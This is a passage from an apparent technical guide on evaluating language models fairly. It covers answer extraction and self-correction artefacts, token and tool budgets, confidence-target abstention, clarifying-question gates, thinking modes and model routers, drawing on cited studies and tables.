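The same error can appear without any training. In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its own reply and answers again, and researchers usually credit a higher second score to the review. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split that change into three parts:

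change in accuracy = content change + correct answers that became readable − correct answers that became unreadable.

The content change is measured only on questions where the extractor could read both the original and the revised answer. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose by 14.5 points after revision. Of these, 13.8 points came from answers that the extractor could read only after revision, and the other 0.7 came from the content change.

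The apparent effect of revision could change sign with the prompt. With prompts that often led Qwen3.5-2B to run out of tokens before answering, revision seemed to lower its MMLU score by 5.3 points. With clearer prompts and more tokens, revision seemed to raise the score by 8.0 points. The content change was close to zero in the first case and slightly negative in the second.

An answer that becomes readable may also have changed, so Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test. They kept the written reasoning, added a short phrase such as "Final answer" and restricted the model to a valid option letter or number, which made every answer readable. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain from revision shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the six combinations of model and task in which at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the test closed between 55% and 85% of the gap between the total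 change and the content change, with a median of 71%. The paper's text gives eight such combinations, but only six in its table meet the threshold. The remaining 5.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B could be real corrections, or the forced ending could have helped the model settle on an answer.

Some effects were real. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B improved slightly on short trivia questions, and the two smallest models changed many readable answers, usually for the worse. The largest apparent gain, 27.5 points on MMLU for Tencent's much bigger Hy3, had a content change of exactly zero, but the zero is based only on the 51% of questions with two readable answers. It is more a reason to doubt the 27.5-point gain than a measurement of how well Hy3 corrects itself.

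### When a format gain is worth having

When other software has to parse the answer, a format gain is a real improvement, and the right measure is the strict score with the product's own parser. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, reporting the strict score as the result and using a lenient score only to work out why a model failed. But the benefit is limited to one format. Chang and colleagues found that training on boxed answers can make a model worse at another format that the software requests.

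A team should also check whether changing the parser would achieve the same result as fine-tuning on JSON, since it would probably take less work. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that labels claims as true or false in JSON. A strict parser rejected 58.3% of the model's 6,175 replies, mostly because the model added an explanation after a valid label. A parser that took the first valid label anywhere in the reply rejected 1.9%.

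Switching from the strict parser to the relaxed one raised reported accuracy only from 85.68% to 90.17%, evidently because replies that the parser rejected were left out of the calculation. If they were counted as wrong, accuracy would be about 36% with the strict parser and 88% with the relaxed one. On one group of true claims, however, accuracy among the readable replies fell from 79.05% to 71.50%, because the newly readable answers were more often wrong.

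### How to check an extractor

An evaluator should store every reply untrimmed, with its prompt and the reason generation stopped. Re-scoring then takes little compute, because the replies don't need to be generated again. Lyu's main set of outputs took about 30 hours of GPU time to generate, but all the scoring afterwards could run on a laptop.

It matters why a model stopped writing, because an extractor can't find an answer that the model never wrote. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), tight length caps left about 95% of two reasoning models' replies without a readable answer. The researchers let the models finish reasoning and then asked for the chosen option in a separate call with a fixed output format, which made at least 96% of the replies usable. They also recorded which method produced each answer. This is worth recording in other evaluations, because a baseline with many answers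 recovered through the separate call was in effect tested differently.

Evaluators should next report the extraction rate, the share of replies in which the extractor finds an answer, separately for each model and benchmark. They can measure it on the baseline before training, and a low rate leaves room for a format gain. Similar rates for the base and trained models are reassuring, but Lyu's limit of a 20-point difference is rather generous. On one set of outputs, a loose extractor found answers in 80.4% of the base model's replies and 99.8% of the trained model's. That 19.4-point difference is within the limit, yet the measured gain was 14.2 points, compared with 3.8 points using the fixed extractor, which found answers in 93.4% and 96.0% of replies.

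The evaluator should then re-score both models' outputs with a second extractor that looks for the answer in different places, because two extractors that both read the last boxed answer will agree even when both are wrong. If the gain hardly changes, the extractor is unlikely to be its source. If it changes a lot, the evaluator should read the replies on which the two extractors disagree.

A person should read the replies without knowing which model wrote them or seeing the answer key. Lyu told the language-model readers not to solve the problem, to take the last answer if the reply changed its answer, to ignore any further questions the model made up, and to record "none" if the reply didn't commit to an answer. These instructions would suit people too. Reading the replies soon exposes faults that don't appear in any summary figure. One public extractor returned the entire reply when it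 found no box, and because Lyu's scoring looked only at the first character, a reply that opened with "Answer" counted as option A.

Reading mainly the replies on which two extractors disagree gives a more precise estimate of an extractor's error rate for the same amount of reading. Suppose two extractors disagree on 20% of a model's replies, and the first is wrong in half of those and right wherever they agree. Reading 100 replies drawn from the whole set estimates its error rate of 10% with a standard error of 3 points. Reading 100 of the disagreements reduces the standard error to 1 point. Some of the sample should still come from replies on which the extractors agree, because both can be wrong. *LogicSkills* (2026) describes a check that involved little human reading. GPT-4o judged 100 extractions made by another language model and flagged five, and a person reviewed those five and ten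 others. The resulting accuracy of 98–99% depends almost entirely on GPT-4o having missed no errors in the 85 extractions that nobody read.

Answers that can't be read from the output should stay in the denominator and count as wrong, because they are rarely a random sample. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), replies without a readable answer became more common as maths problems got harder, reaching 18.1% at the top level for a 1.5B model and 13.3% for a 3B one. Dropping them would remove hard problems from the test, and more of them for the weaker model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drops unreadable replies, but there were only 71 among 102,048, and it reports the rate for each model and benchmark, so readers can see that dropping them has little effect on the results.

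Counting unread answers as wrong can still be unfair to a model that writes correct answers in unusual places, so the report should include a range. If u₀ and u₁ are the shares of unread replies from the baseline and the trained model, and the extractor has read the rest correctly, then

gain − u₀ ≤ true gain ≤ gain + u₁.

In Lyu's ARC-Challenge example, the fixed extractor failed to read 11.2% of the base model's replies and 1.4% of the trained model's. It showed a gain of 9.8 points, but the true gain could be anywhere from −1.4 to 11.2 points, depending on how many of the unread replies were correct. Dropping those replies would have given a gain of 1.2 points. This happens to be close to the gain measured with language-model readers, but an evaluator could not have known that without having someone read the replies.

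## Keeping cost and budget signals the same

Two models with equally suitable templates and the same extractor can still receive different information about their resource use. One may get a running count of its remaining tokens while the other gets no count. Or both may get the count, but only one was trained to use it. Either difference can change how much a model writes or how many tools it calls, and therefore its score.

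### What a model can read about cost

| Cost signal | Example of what the model might read |
|---|---|
| Token budget | You have 4,000 tokens for reasoning. |
| Remaining context | 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used |
| Effort level | Reasoning: medium |
| Tool price | Each search costs $50, and you have $10,000 in total. |
| Penalty for a wrong answer | A wrong answer loses one point, and leaving the question blank loses nothing. |

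*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal budgets, mainly tokens, from external ones, such as money, time or warehouse space. An evaluator may need to track both, because a model can save tokens by making more paid searches.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a budget signal used commercially. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for everything Claude does in response to one user message. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown, which falls as the model thinks, calls tools and reads the results. The budget is advisory, so Claude can exceed it. The separate `max_tokens` setting puts a hard cap on each request, and an effort setting controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step.

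Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts a task budget and Sonnet 5 does not, so a team that upgrades to Sonnet 5.5 and turns on the budget changes the weights and the budget signal at once. To separate the two effects, the team would have to test both models without a task budget, or write its own budget countdown into both prompts.

Anthropic's count of remaining context can also start from a different total in different products, even when they use the same model. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* listed 200,000 tokens as the default and 500,000 for the enterprise version of its chat app.

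### How a price becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning can include a cost by subtracting it from the reward:

objective = average of (reward − price × usage)

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each tool call subtracts 0.02. Another call is then worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. Training pushes the model towards the amount of tool use that suits this penalty.

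If the price of a call is fixed and hidden during training, the model can only learn one level of usage, and it will keep that level in products where calls are cheaper or more expensive. Printing the fixed price in the prompt changes little, because the model still has no reason to learn what other prices would mean. If the price is visible and varies between examples, the model gets more reward by reading it and adjusting its usage.

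*StartLux-Decision* (2026) shows that a reward penalty for reasoning beyond a soft budget can strongly affect accuracy. A 512-token budget roughly halved the length of the reasoning and gave 52.9% accuracy on decisions that need a lot of computation. Without the penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but about a third of the replies hit the 4,096-token limit. On held-out tasks, the same changes moved accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

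A length cap in training acts like an extreme length penalty, since tokens up to the cap don't reduce the reward and one more removes it entirely. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small reasoning models on maths under such caps, without mentioning the cap in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3.5-4B on 60 AIME problems, before and after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens.

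| Token cap at test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Untrained, with a forced answer at the cap | 9.4 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 79.4 |
| Trained | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

An evaluator who tested only at the training cap would report a gain of 41 points, but with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 22 points lower than the untrained one. The trained model had learned to write short replies. At that limit, its replies averaged about 6,200 tokens across three training runs, compared with 27,300 for the untrained model. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main training runs.

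The middle row of the table helps show how much of the gain at low budgets came from finishing in time. When the untrained model reached the cap without an answer, software ended its reasoning and gave it up to 120 extra tokens to state one. This reduces the trained model's lead at 8,000 tokens from 41 points to 29, so most of the gain at that budget remains. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forcing an answer at about 4,000 tokens raised the untrained model's score from 4.0% to 60.3%. A version trained with a 4,000-token cap scored only about 69% on the same questions, even with 64,000 tokens. Most of its lead at 4,000 tokens must therefore have come from finishing in time.

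Stopping early does not fully explain the lower accuracy at large budgets. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made the 4,000-token version continue by repeatedly adding the word "Wait", it wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem but was no more accurate with a 64,000-token budget. Supervised fine-tuning could produce the same effect. With the largest test budget, the model scored 83.0% after training on its own solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, but 40.4% after training on longer solutions that software had cut off and closed with a forced answer. None of the methods they tried kept both the full gain at low budgets and the untrained model's accuracy at high ones.

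They also trained versions with the budget stated in every prompt, and then tested these with room for 64,000 tokens:

| Model | Budget stated at test | Average reply (tokens) | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 27,300 | 76.1 |
| Untrained | 4,000 | 23,400 | 76.1 |
| Untrained | 16,000 | 23,400 | 77.2 |
| Trained with 4,000 stated | None | 5,600 | 52.2 |
| Trained with 4,000 stated | 4,000 | 2,500 | 38.3 |
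| Trained with 16,000 stated | None | 10,600 | 65.0 |
| Trained with 16,000 stated | 16,000 | 9,300 | 59.4 |

The untrained model wrote somewhat less when the prompt stated a token budget, but the reduction was the same for 4,000 tokens as for 16,000. It was apparently responding to the presence of the sentence, not to the number. The trained versions wrote much less than the untrained model even without the sentence, so most of the reduction came from training. Adding the sentence shortened their replies further and lowered their accuracy, although they had plenty of tokens left.

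*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 did not reliably keep to a thinking budget stated in its prompt. In a small experiment on arithmetic puzzles, the researchers rewarded a model for staying close to the budget, and it began to check its own length while reasoning. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains with many budgets and inserts special tokens that mark how much of the budget is left, from seven eighths down to one eighth. It tests budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens. Training with many budgets is closer to what a product with adjustable budgets needs, but it complicates the choice of baseline. An untrained model has never seen the special tokens, so a fair test should give it the same information in ordinary words.

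### A budget display that helps without training

Some models use a budget display the first time they see one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this on agents that could search the web and open pages, with up to 100 calls to each tool. Their Budget Tracker adds a short guide to the first prompt on using tools at different budget levels. After each tool result, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The weights stay the same. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs.

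| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

The gains are only 1.0 to 2.6 points, and some are no larger than the variation between runs, but all nine are positive. A fine-tuned agent with the display would therefore probably beat a baseline without it by a point or two, even if training had no effect. The baseline needs the same display, including the guide, because the experiment doesn't show whether the count or the guide's advice produced the gains.

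With a limit of 10 calls per tool on BrowseComp, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 10.3% to 12.8% and the average cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. The extra spending explains only part of the improvement. Without the tracker, the agent scored 10.5% at 8.0 cents with a limit of 30 calls, and 12.6% at 9.9 cents with a limit of 100. The agent with the tracker matched that last score for about a third less money.

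Liu and colleagues found that agents without the display often stopped with most of their budget unused because they had concluded that their answer was good enough or that they were stuck. A display can therefore lead a model to do more work as well as less.

### Prices that models read but do not follow

Models respond less well when they have to save money. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions, a total budget of $10,000 and a price per web search that ranged from zero to the whole budget. Before each question, the prompt stated how many questions the model had answered and how many searches it had made. One version of the prompt also stated how many more searches the model could afford.

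In that version, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to keeping within it. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral Small 3.1 responded only weakly to the price, and Gemma 3 and another Qwen model often overspent even at prices above $50, where the budget covers fewer than 200 searches. When the models had to work out themselves how many searches they could afford, none of them controlled its spending. Stating the cost also made search slightly less helpful to most models' answers, and much less helpful to Llama's and Mistral's.

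These results don't contradict the Budget Tracker's. The tracker shows the remaining calls within a single task, and the software stops the agent when they run out. Wu and colleagues asked models to ration a budget over hundreds of separate questions and counted what they would have spent if nothing enforced it. Most of their models were also smaller. So a display should give the remaining amount rather than leave the model to calculate it. Models are also poor at estimating what they will need. Lin and colleagues recorded five frontier models' complete runs in four environments, then showed each model its own run up to a certain step and asked how much more budget it would take to finish. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were more often too low than too high.

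Some models can plan around prices they have never seen. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drew new tool prices for every travel-planning task, so a model could not rely on memorized ones. GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence of tools in 95.5% of the shorter tasks. Its success rate fell below 75% on the longest tasks and to about 35% when prices changed unannounced partway through. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a test with stable prices would still miss failures to adapt to price changes.

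Whether a model responds to a limited budget can also depend on the kind of action. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gives an agent 60 maths problems of eight types in random order and lets it write at most three reusable scripts. Three of the types are common, so the agent does best by waiting until a type repeats before writing a script for it. An abstract version presents the same sequence as coloured balls to keep or pass. Four frontier models made 4% to 28% of their choices at a type's first appearance in the abstract version, but 88% to 100% when they had to write working scripts.

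Writing a script early wasn't clearly a mistake given what the models knew. In Wang and Xu's simulations, an agent that starts with no idea which types are common gains only 0.3 points by waiting for a repeat, although it gains 8.4 on the benchmark's actual sequences. Their experiment with charges on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives clearer evidence. Each solved problem earned one point, and each new commitment carried a stated charge. By their calculation, a type seen on the first draw would come up only about 13 more times on average, so committing to it isn't worth a 24-point charge. When the charge rose from 0 to 24 points, the share of first appearances on which Haiku committed fell from 22.7% to 5.7% in the abstract version, but barely changed, from 97.3% to 98.6%, when it had to write code to commit.

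Training on the abstract game reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's share of first-appearance choices from 74% to 6%, and the new behaviour carried over to coins and arrows. It didn't carry over to maths problems, where the share was 62% before training and 69% after, even though the model didn't have to write any code. The experiment covers one fairly small model and 20 training steps, and when the task did require code, the trained model gave no usable decision on 73% of its turns. Transfer can clearly fail, but better training might achieve it. Developers who train a model to budget on a simulated task should test it on the real task before claiming that it has learned a general skill.

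### Comparing models at equal spend

Suppose that a baseline answers 60% of questions correctly with an average of 2 tool calls per task, and a tuned model answers 66% correctly with 5. If p is the price of a call, measured in correct answers, the value of each model per task is

value = accuracy − p × calls.

The two models tie when

0.60 − 2p = 0.66 − 5p, so p = 0.02.

At this price of 0.02 per call, 50 calls are worth one correct answer. The tuned model scores higher if calls cost 0.01 each (0.61 to 0.58), but the baseline scores higher if they cost 0.03 (0.54 to 0.51). A buyer can't tell which case applies from a report that gives only the 6-point gain.

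The tie price and the original two scores don't show whether the tuned model uses its calls any better than the baseline. The baseline might reach 67% if its prompt encouraged it to make 5 calls. Training would then have taught the tuned model mainly to make more calls, and no price would make it the better choice. But the baseline might reach only 61% with 5 calls, in which case the tuned model is 5 points better with the same number of calls.

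To distinguish them, an evaluator needs to run both models at several token budgets and plot each model's accuracy against its average token use. If one curve is higher everywhere, that model is better at every budget. If the curves cross, as they do between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens in the AIME table, the evaluator should report where, because a single accuracy score would not show it.

The horizontal axis should show what the models actually spent and not what they were allowed to spend. In the Budget Tracker test, two agents with the same 10-call limits differed in cost by 31%. When tokens and tool calls both matter, Liu and colleagues convert them into money:

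total cost = token cost + sum over tools of (calls × price per call)

The token countdown a model sees may not match the bill. In an example from Anthropic, an agent makes three requests, and each one resends the conversation so far. The developer's software sends about 20,800 input tokens in total, and the model generates another 15,000. The countdown falls by only 19,000 because it counts each piece of text once. Prices can also change after the test, so publishing token and call counts separately lets readers recalculate the cost.

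Each model also needs a reasonable way to finish when its budget runs out. If the evaluator cuts off a baseline in the middle of its reasoning and scores it zero, the score doesn't distinguish poor pacing from inability to solve the problem. The evaluator can report that score as the performance users would get under a hard cap, and add a second curve where both models are made to give a final answer when the budget runs out.

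### Training with a budget and testing whether it matters

If a product lets users set a budget, its builder should vary the budget in training across at least the range the product will offer, and include long successful replies as well as short ones in the training data. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest both steps to keep the benefit of larger budgets, but haven't tested them. If the product has only one budget and will keep it, a fixed training cap may be a good way to save money. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the model they trained with an 8,000-token cap scored only 1.0 point below the untrained one at the largest budget, and its replies averaged about 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300.

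The cost or budget signal should have the same wording, units and update schedule in training as in the product. A model trained on "calls remaining" may not respond correctly to a price in dollars, and one trained with a budget stated once at the start may not react to a running count.

The test should include budgets not used in training, both between and outside the training values. Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget near the 99th percentile of that distribution. An evaluator can use the same measurement to choose some budgets that will rarely matter and some that will force the model to use fewer tokens.

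Finally, the evaluator can remove the budget signal or make it false while keeping the real limit the same. Both models should answer the same questions with a correct budget, no budget, a budget much too low and one much too high. The real limit has to be high, or cut-off replies will obscure the signal's effect.

| What happens to the model's usage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It stays the same in all four conditions | The model ignores the signal, and any savings since training are habit |
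| It changes when a budget appears, but not with the number | The model reacts to the wording |
| It rises and falls with the stated number | The model uses the signal |

False budgets can also occur by accident. When a developer's own software summarizes a long conversation to save space, Anthropic's servers can't calculate how much of the task budget the deleted messages used. Unless the developer passes on the remaining amount, the countdown resets to the full total, and a model that follows it will plan as if it still had the tokens it has already used.

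## Decision gates: comparing models that choose when to answer, ask or act

A budget affects how much work a model does on a question, while a gate can stop it from answering. Two models with different gates therefore answer different sets of questions, which makes their accuracy hard to compare.

Some gates are part of the model's weights. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was not told how confident it had to be, and it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. Other gates are software outside the model. The software can compute a confidence score and withhold any answer below a threshold, so a developer can make the product more cautious without retraining. A router is a gate that chooses which model answers, or whether a model should reason at length first.

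### Coverage and accuracy on answered questions

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Accuracy on answered questions is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given. Their product is the ordinary score, with all questions in the denominator:

score = coverage × accuracy on answered questions

Moving a threshold changes both factors, even though the model's answers stay the same. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested this on stored replies to 2,368 questions, half of them unanswerable. Its gate used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate the probability that a question had no answer. If the probability was above the threshold, software replaced the reply with a refusal, which counted as correct on the unanswerable questions.

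| Threshold | Qwen3.5-9B, correct (%) | Granite 4.1 8B, correct (%) | Qwen's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 58.9 | 52.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 60.3 | 44.1 | 16.2 |

An evaluator could report a lead of either 3 or 16 points from the same replies. At the highest threshold, Granite refused 38% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen still refused 78%.

### Comparing two models at equal coverage

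Suppose a baseline model answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 70 right. A tuned model answers only 70 of them and gets 60 right. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 70% to 86%, but the number of right answers falls by 10.

Which model is better depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, the baseline scores 70 − 30k and the tuned model 60 − 10k. They tie when

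70 − 30k = 60 − 10k, so k = 0.5.

At k = 0.2, the baseline leads by 64 to 58. At k = 1, the tuned model leads by 50 to 40.

This calculation helps a buyer choose between the two models as they are, but it doesn't reveal whether the tuned model gives better answers. The baseline never had a chance to decline. To give it one, the evaluator can rank its answers by confidence, using for example the probability it gave to each answer or the agreement among repeated attempts, and drop the lowest 30. This doesn't require the answer key. The result depends on how well the baseline's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones:

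| What the 30 dropped answers contain | Right answers left, out of 70 | Accuracy on answered questions (%) | Comparison with the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 right, 9 wrong (no better than chance) | 49 | 70 | Tuned model leads by 11 right answers |
| 10 right, 20 wrong | 60 | 86 | Tie |
| 5 right, 25 wrong | 65 | 93 | Baseline leads by 5 right answers |

If the two models tie, a threshold on the baseline would have done as much as the training. If the tuned model does better, it either can answer more questions correctly or is better at detecting its own errors. The evaluator can distinguish these by making the tuned model answer the other 30 questions. If it gets 10 of them right, its total is 70, the same as the baseline's, and training has improved only its choice of when to answer.

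A real comparison needs far more than 100 questions. It should also test the models at several levels of coverage, because one model may do better when answering nearly every question and the other when answering only if it is almost certain.

### Stating the confidence target in the prompt

Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Their proposal, which came largely from OpenAI, is to state a confidence target t with each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). If the model's answer has probability q of being right,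 its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (q − t) ÷ (1 − t),

which is positive only when q is above t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The tie at k = 0.5 in the invented example corresponds to a target of one third. This fits the numbers there, since the baseline gave 10 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones than the tuned model.

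Without a stated target, each model uses the level of caution it learned in training. If Gemma's confidence matches its accuracy, its boundary of 39% suits a penalty of about 0.6, but it would be far too low for medical questions. A stated target gives both models the same rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding such targets to established benchmarks and comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets.

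Training models to follow a stated confidence target has been hard. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put random targets in the training prompts and applied the matching penalties, but the trained model made about the same number of errors at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the problem to one step in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several replies to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose four replies are right and four are wrong. The rewards for right and wrong replies are 1 and −1 at a target of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

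He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, which would otherwise have dominated training. Their trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base then responded to the target. These are approximate results over eight benchmarks, in percent:

| Stated target | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
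| 0.1 | 81 | 68 | 55 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 81 | 41 | 10 |

The model still missed the higher target by 9 points. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell short by an average of 38 points across ten targets. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether a model meets a stated target.

He and colleagues also set the target to zero, which requires an answer to every question. The model then scored 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for the same base model after ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards. An evaluator who compared 81% with 58.2% would report a gain of 23 points between two models that are about equally accurate when both have to answer.

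They also compared a 30B version with RLCR, a method that trains a model to state its confidence and leaves the threshold to outside software. For the same high target, the model with the learned gate abstained more, but when both models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. The learned gate did slightly better when each question had equal weight, and RLCR did slightly better when each benchmark had equal weight. The learned gate's practical advantage was finer control. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would change nothing.

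### Gates that ask the user a question

When a request lacks a necessary detail, a model can ask for it. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time, and trained a probe to detect whether the user had given enough information. If the probe's estimated chance of missing information was 50% or more, the model had to ask a clarifying question. A simulated user answered with a piece not yet revealed.

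The researchers compared the probe gate with three others. The oracle gate used the true labels, so it asked exactly when necessary information was missing. The random gate asked as often as the probe gate in each conversation, but at random times. The position gate kept asking until the user had revealed every piece of information in the script. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

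| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Oracle gate | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Position gate | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| No gate, with a recap of all the user's messages | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

The probe gate beat the random gate by 14 to 28 points. Since both asked equally often, the difference must come from when they asked. The oracle gate was at most 8 points better than the probe gate, so a more accurate detector would add little. However, the probe gate was clearly better than no gate only for Granite and Gemma. It was clearly worse for Qwen and not reliably different for Ministral. For Qwen and Granite, repeating the user's messages before the final answer beat the probe gate by 14 points.

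The oracle gate perfectly detects missing information, but it doesn't set an upper limit on success. The position gate beat it in all four models, perhaps because persistent asking brings out details that help even when they aren't necessary.

One conversation shows why better detection mattered so little. A user wants to know how much a bake sale will raise from 6 trays of 12 muffins at $2 each, after giving away a quarter of them. At the third message, before the user has mentioned the giveaway, the probe estimates only a 35% chance that something is missing, and the model answers $144. When the user mentions the giveaway, the model corrects the total to $108. The benchmark scores only the final result, so the early answer doesn't lower the model's score, but in a product the user might already have acted on it.

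Results also depend on how the simulated user behaves. In an earlier version of the test, the user could not answer clarifying questions, and the probe gate's success was 10 points lower for Qwen and 19 points lower for Granite. A test with an unresponsive user will therefore understate the value of asking, while one with a perfectly cooperative user probably overstates it.

### A gate that sends an agent back to its tools

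A gate can also control when an agent stops working. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models a calculator and grade-school maths problems padded with distracting sentences. The models often stopped too early, so the researchers added G-STEP, a small classifier that runs when the model tries to submit an answer. It either accepts the answer or makes the model take at least one more step with the calculator.

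The tool set-up lowered both models' accuracy, and the gate recovered part of the loss. Qwen3-4B scored 82.6% when it reasoned in plain text with no calculator, but 50.6% with the tool set-up. The gate raised this to 69.1%, and adding a prompt to reflect on each calculation raised it to 74.9%. Qwen3-32B scored 91.2% with plain reasoning and 73.3% with the tool set-up, which the gate raised to 77.0%.

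The gate requires another step whenever the estimated probability that one is needed is at least 5%, and such a low threshold probably leads to many extra steps. A fair test would therefore include a gate that always requires another step and one that requires it at random, as often as the original gate does. If either did as well as G-STEP, the gain would come from the extra steps, and the classifier would be unnecessary.

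### Automatic thinking modes

Many current models can either answer directly or reason at length first, and developers would like software or the model itself to choose. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, compared several ways of choosing on the same models and tasks. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five benchmarks in maths, science and code. (The paper prints averages about 10 points lower, but they don't match its own scores for the five benchmarks.)

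| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 50.9 | 16,400 |
| Never think | 52.4 | 5,500 |
| A prompt lets the model choose | 57.6 | 12,400 |
| The model first rates the difficulty, then software sets the mode | 54.0 | 14,300 |
| Start without thinking, switch when the model seems uncertain | 55.8 | 21,200 |

An evaluator who compared the best method only with "always think" would report a 6.7-point gain and lower token use. "Never think" is the stronger baseline here, and the best method beats it by 5.2 points while using more than twice as many tokens.

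A much simpler gate, which chooses once per benchmark whether to think, does nearly as well, and a gate that chooses for each question should have to beat it. Thinking scored higher on the competition maths and science benchmarks, and not thinking scored higher on the other three. Using the better mode for each benchmark gives an average of 56.0% with about 10,100 tokens. These choices were made after seeing the scores, but there are only five of them, and a product team could make its own using a small sample of its tasks.

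The best method also varied between models. With Qwen3.5-2B, never thinking beat all three automatic methods by more than 4 points. With Seed-OSS-36B, always thinking beat them all by at least 5 points. With Kimi-K2.5, letting the model choose was about 7 points better than always thinking. Evaluators should therefore run both fixed modes on each model. They should also run the "let the model choose" prompt with the mode fixed, because the added instructions may change the answers as well as the mode.

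### Routers between models

Researchers often compare a router with an oracle that counts a question as solved if any model in the pool answers it correctly, which makes the potential gain look very large. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. The best single model scored 65.7% and the oracle 93.7%, a gap of 28 points. The best practical router scored 2.6 points higher than the best single model, closing 9% of the gap. Across four benchmarks, the best routers closed between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap.

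The oracle is scored using the correct answers, which a router doesn't have when it chooses a model from the question. Suppose eight models guess independently on questions with four options. Each scores 25%, but at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of the questions. The oracle gap is then 65 points, and no router could recover any of it. Real gaps are mostly not due to such luck. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, sampled ten answers per question on one benchmark and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap remained. But even a model's real strengths can be impossible to predict from the question.

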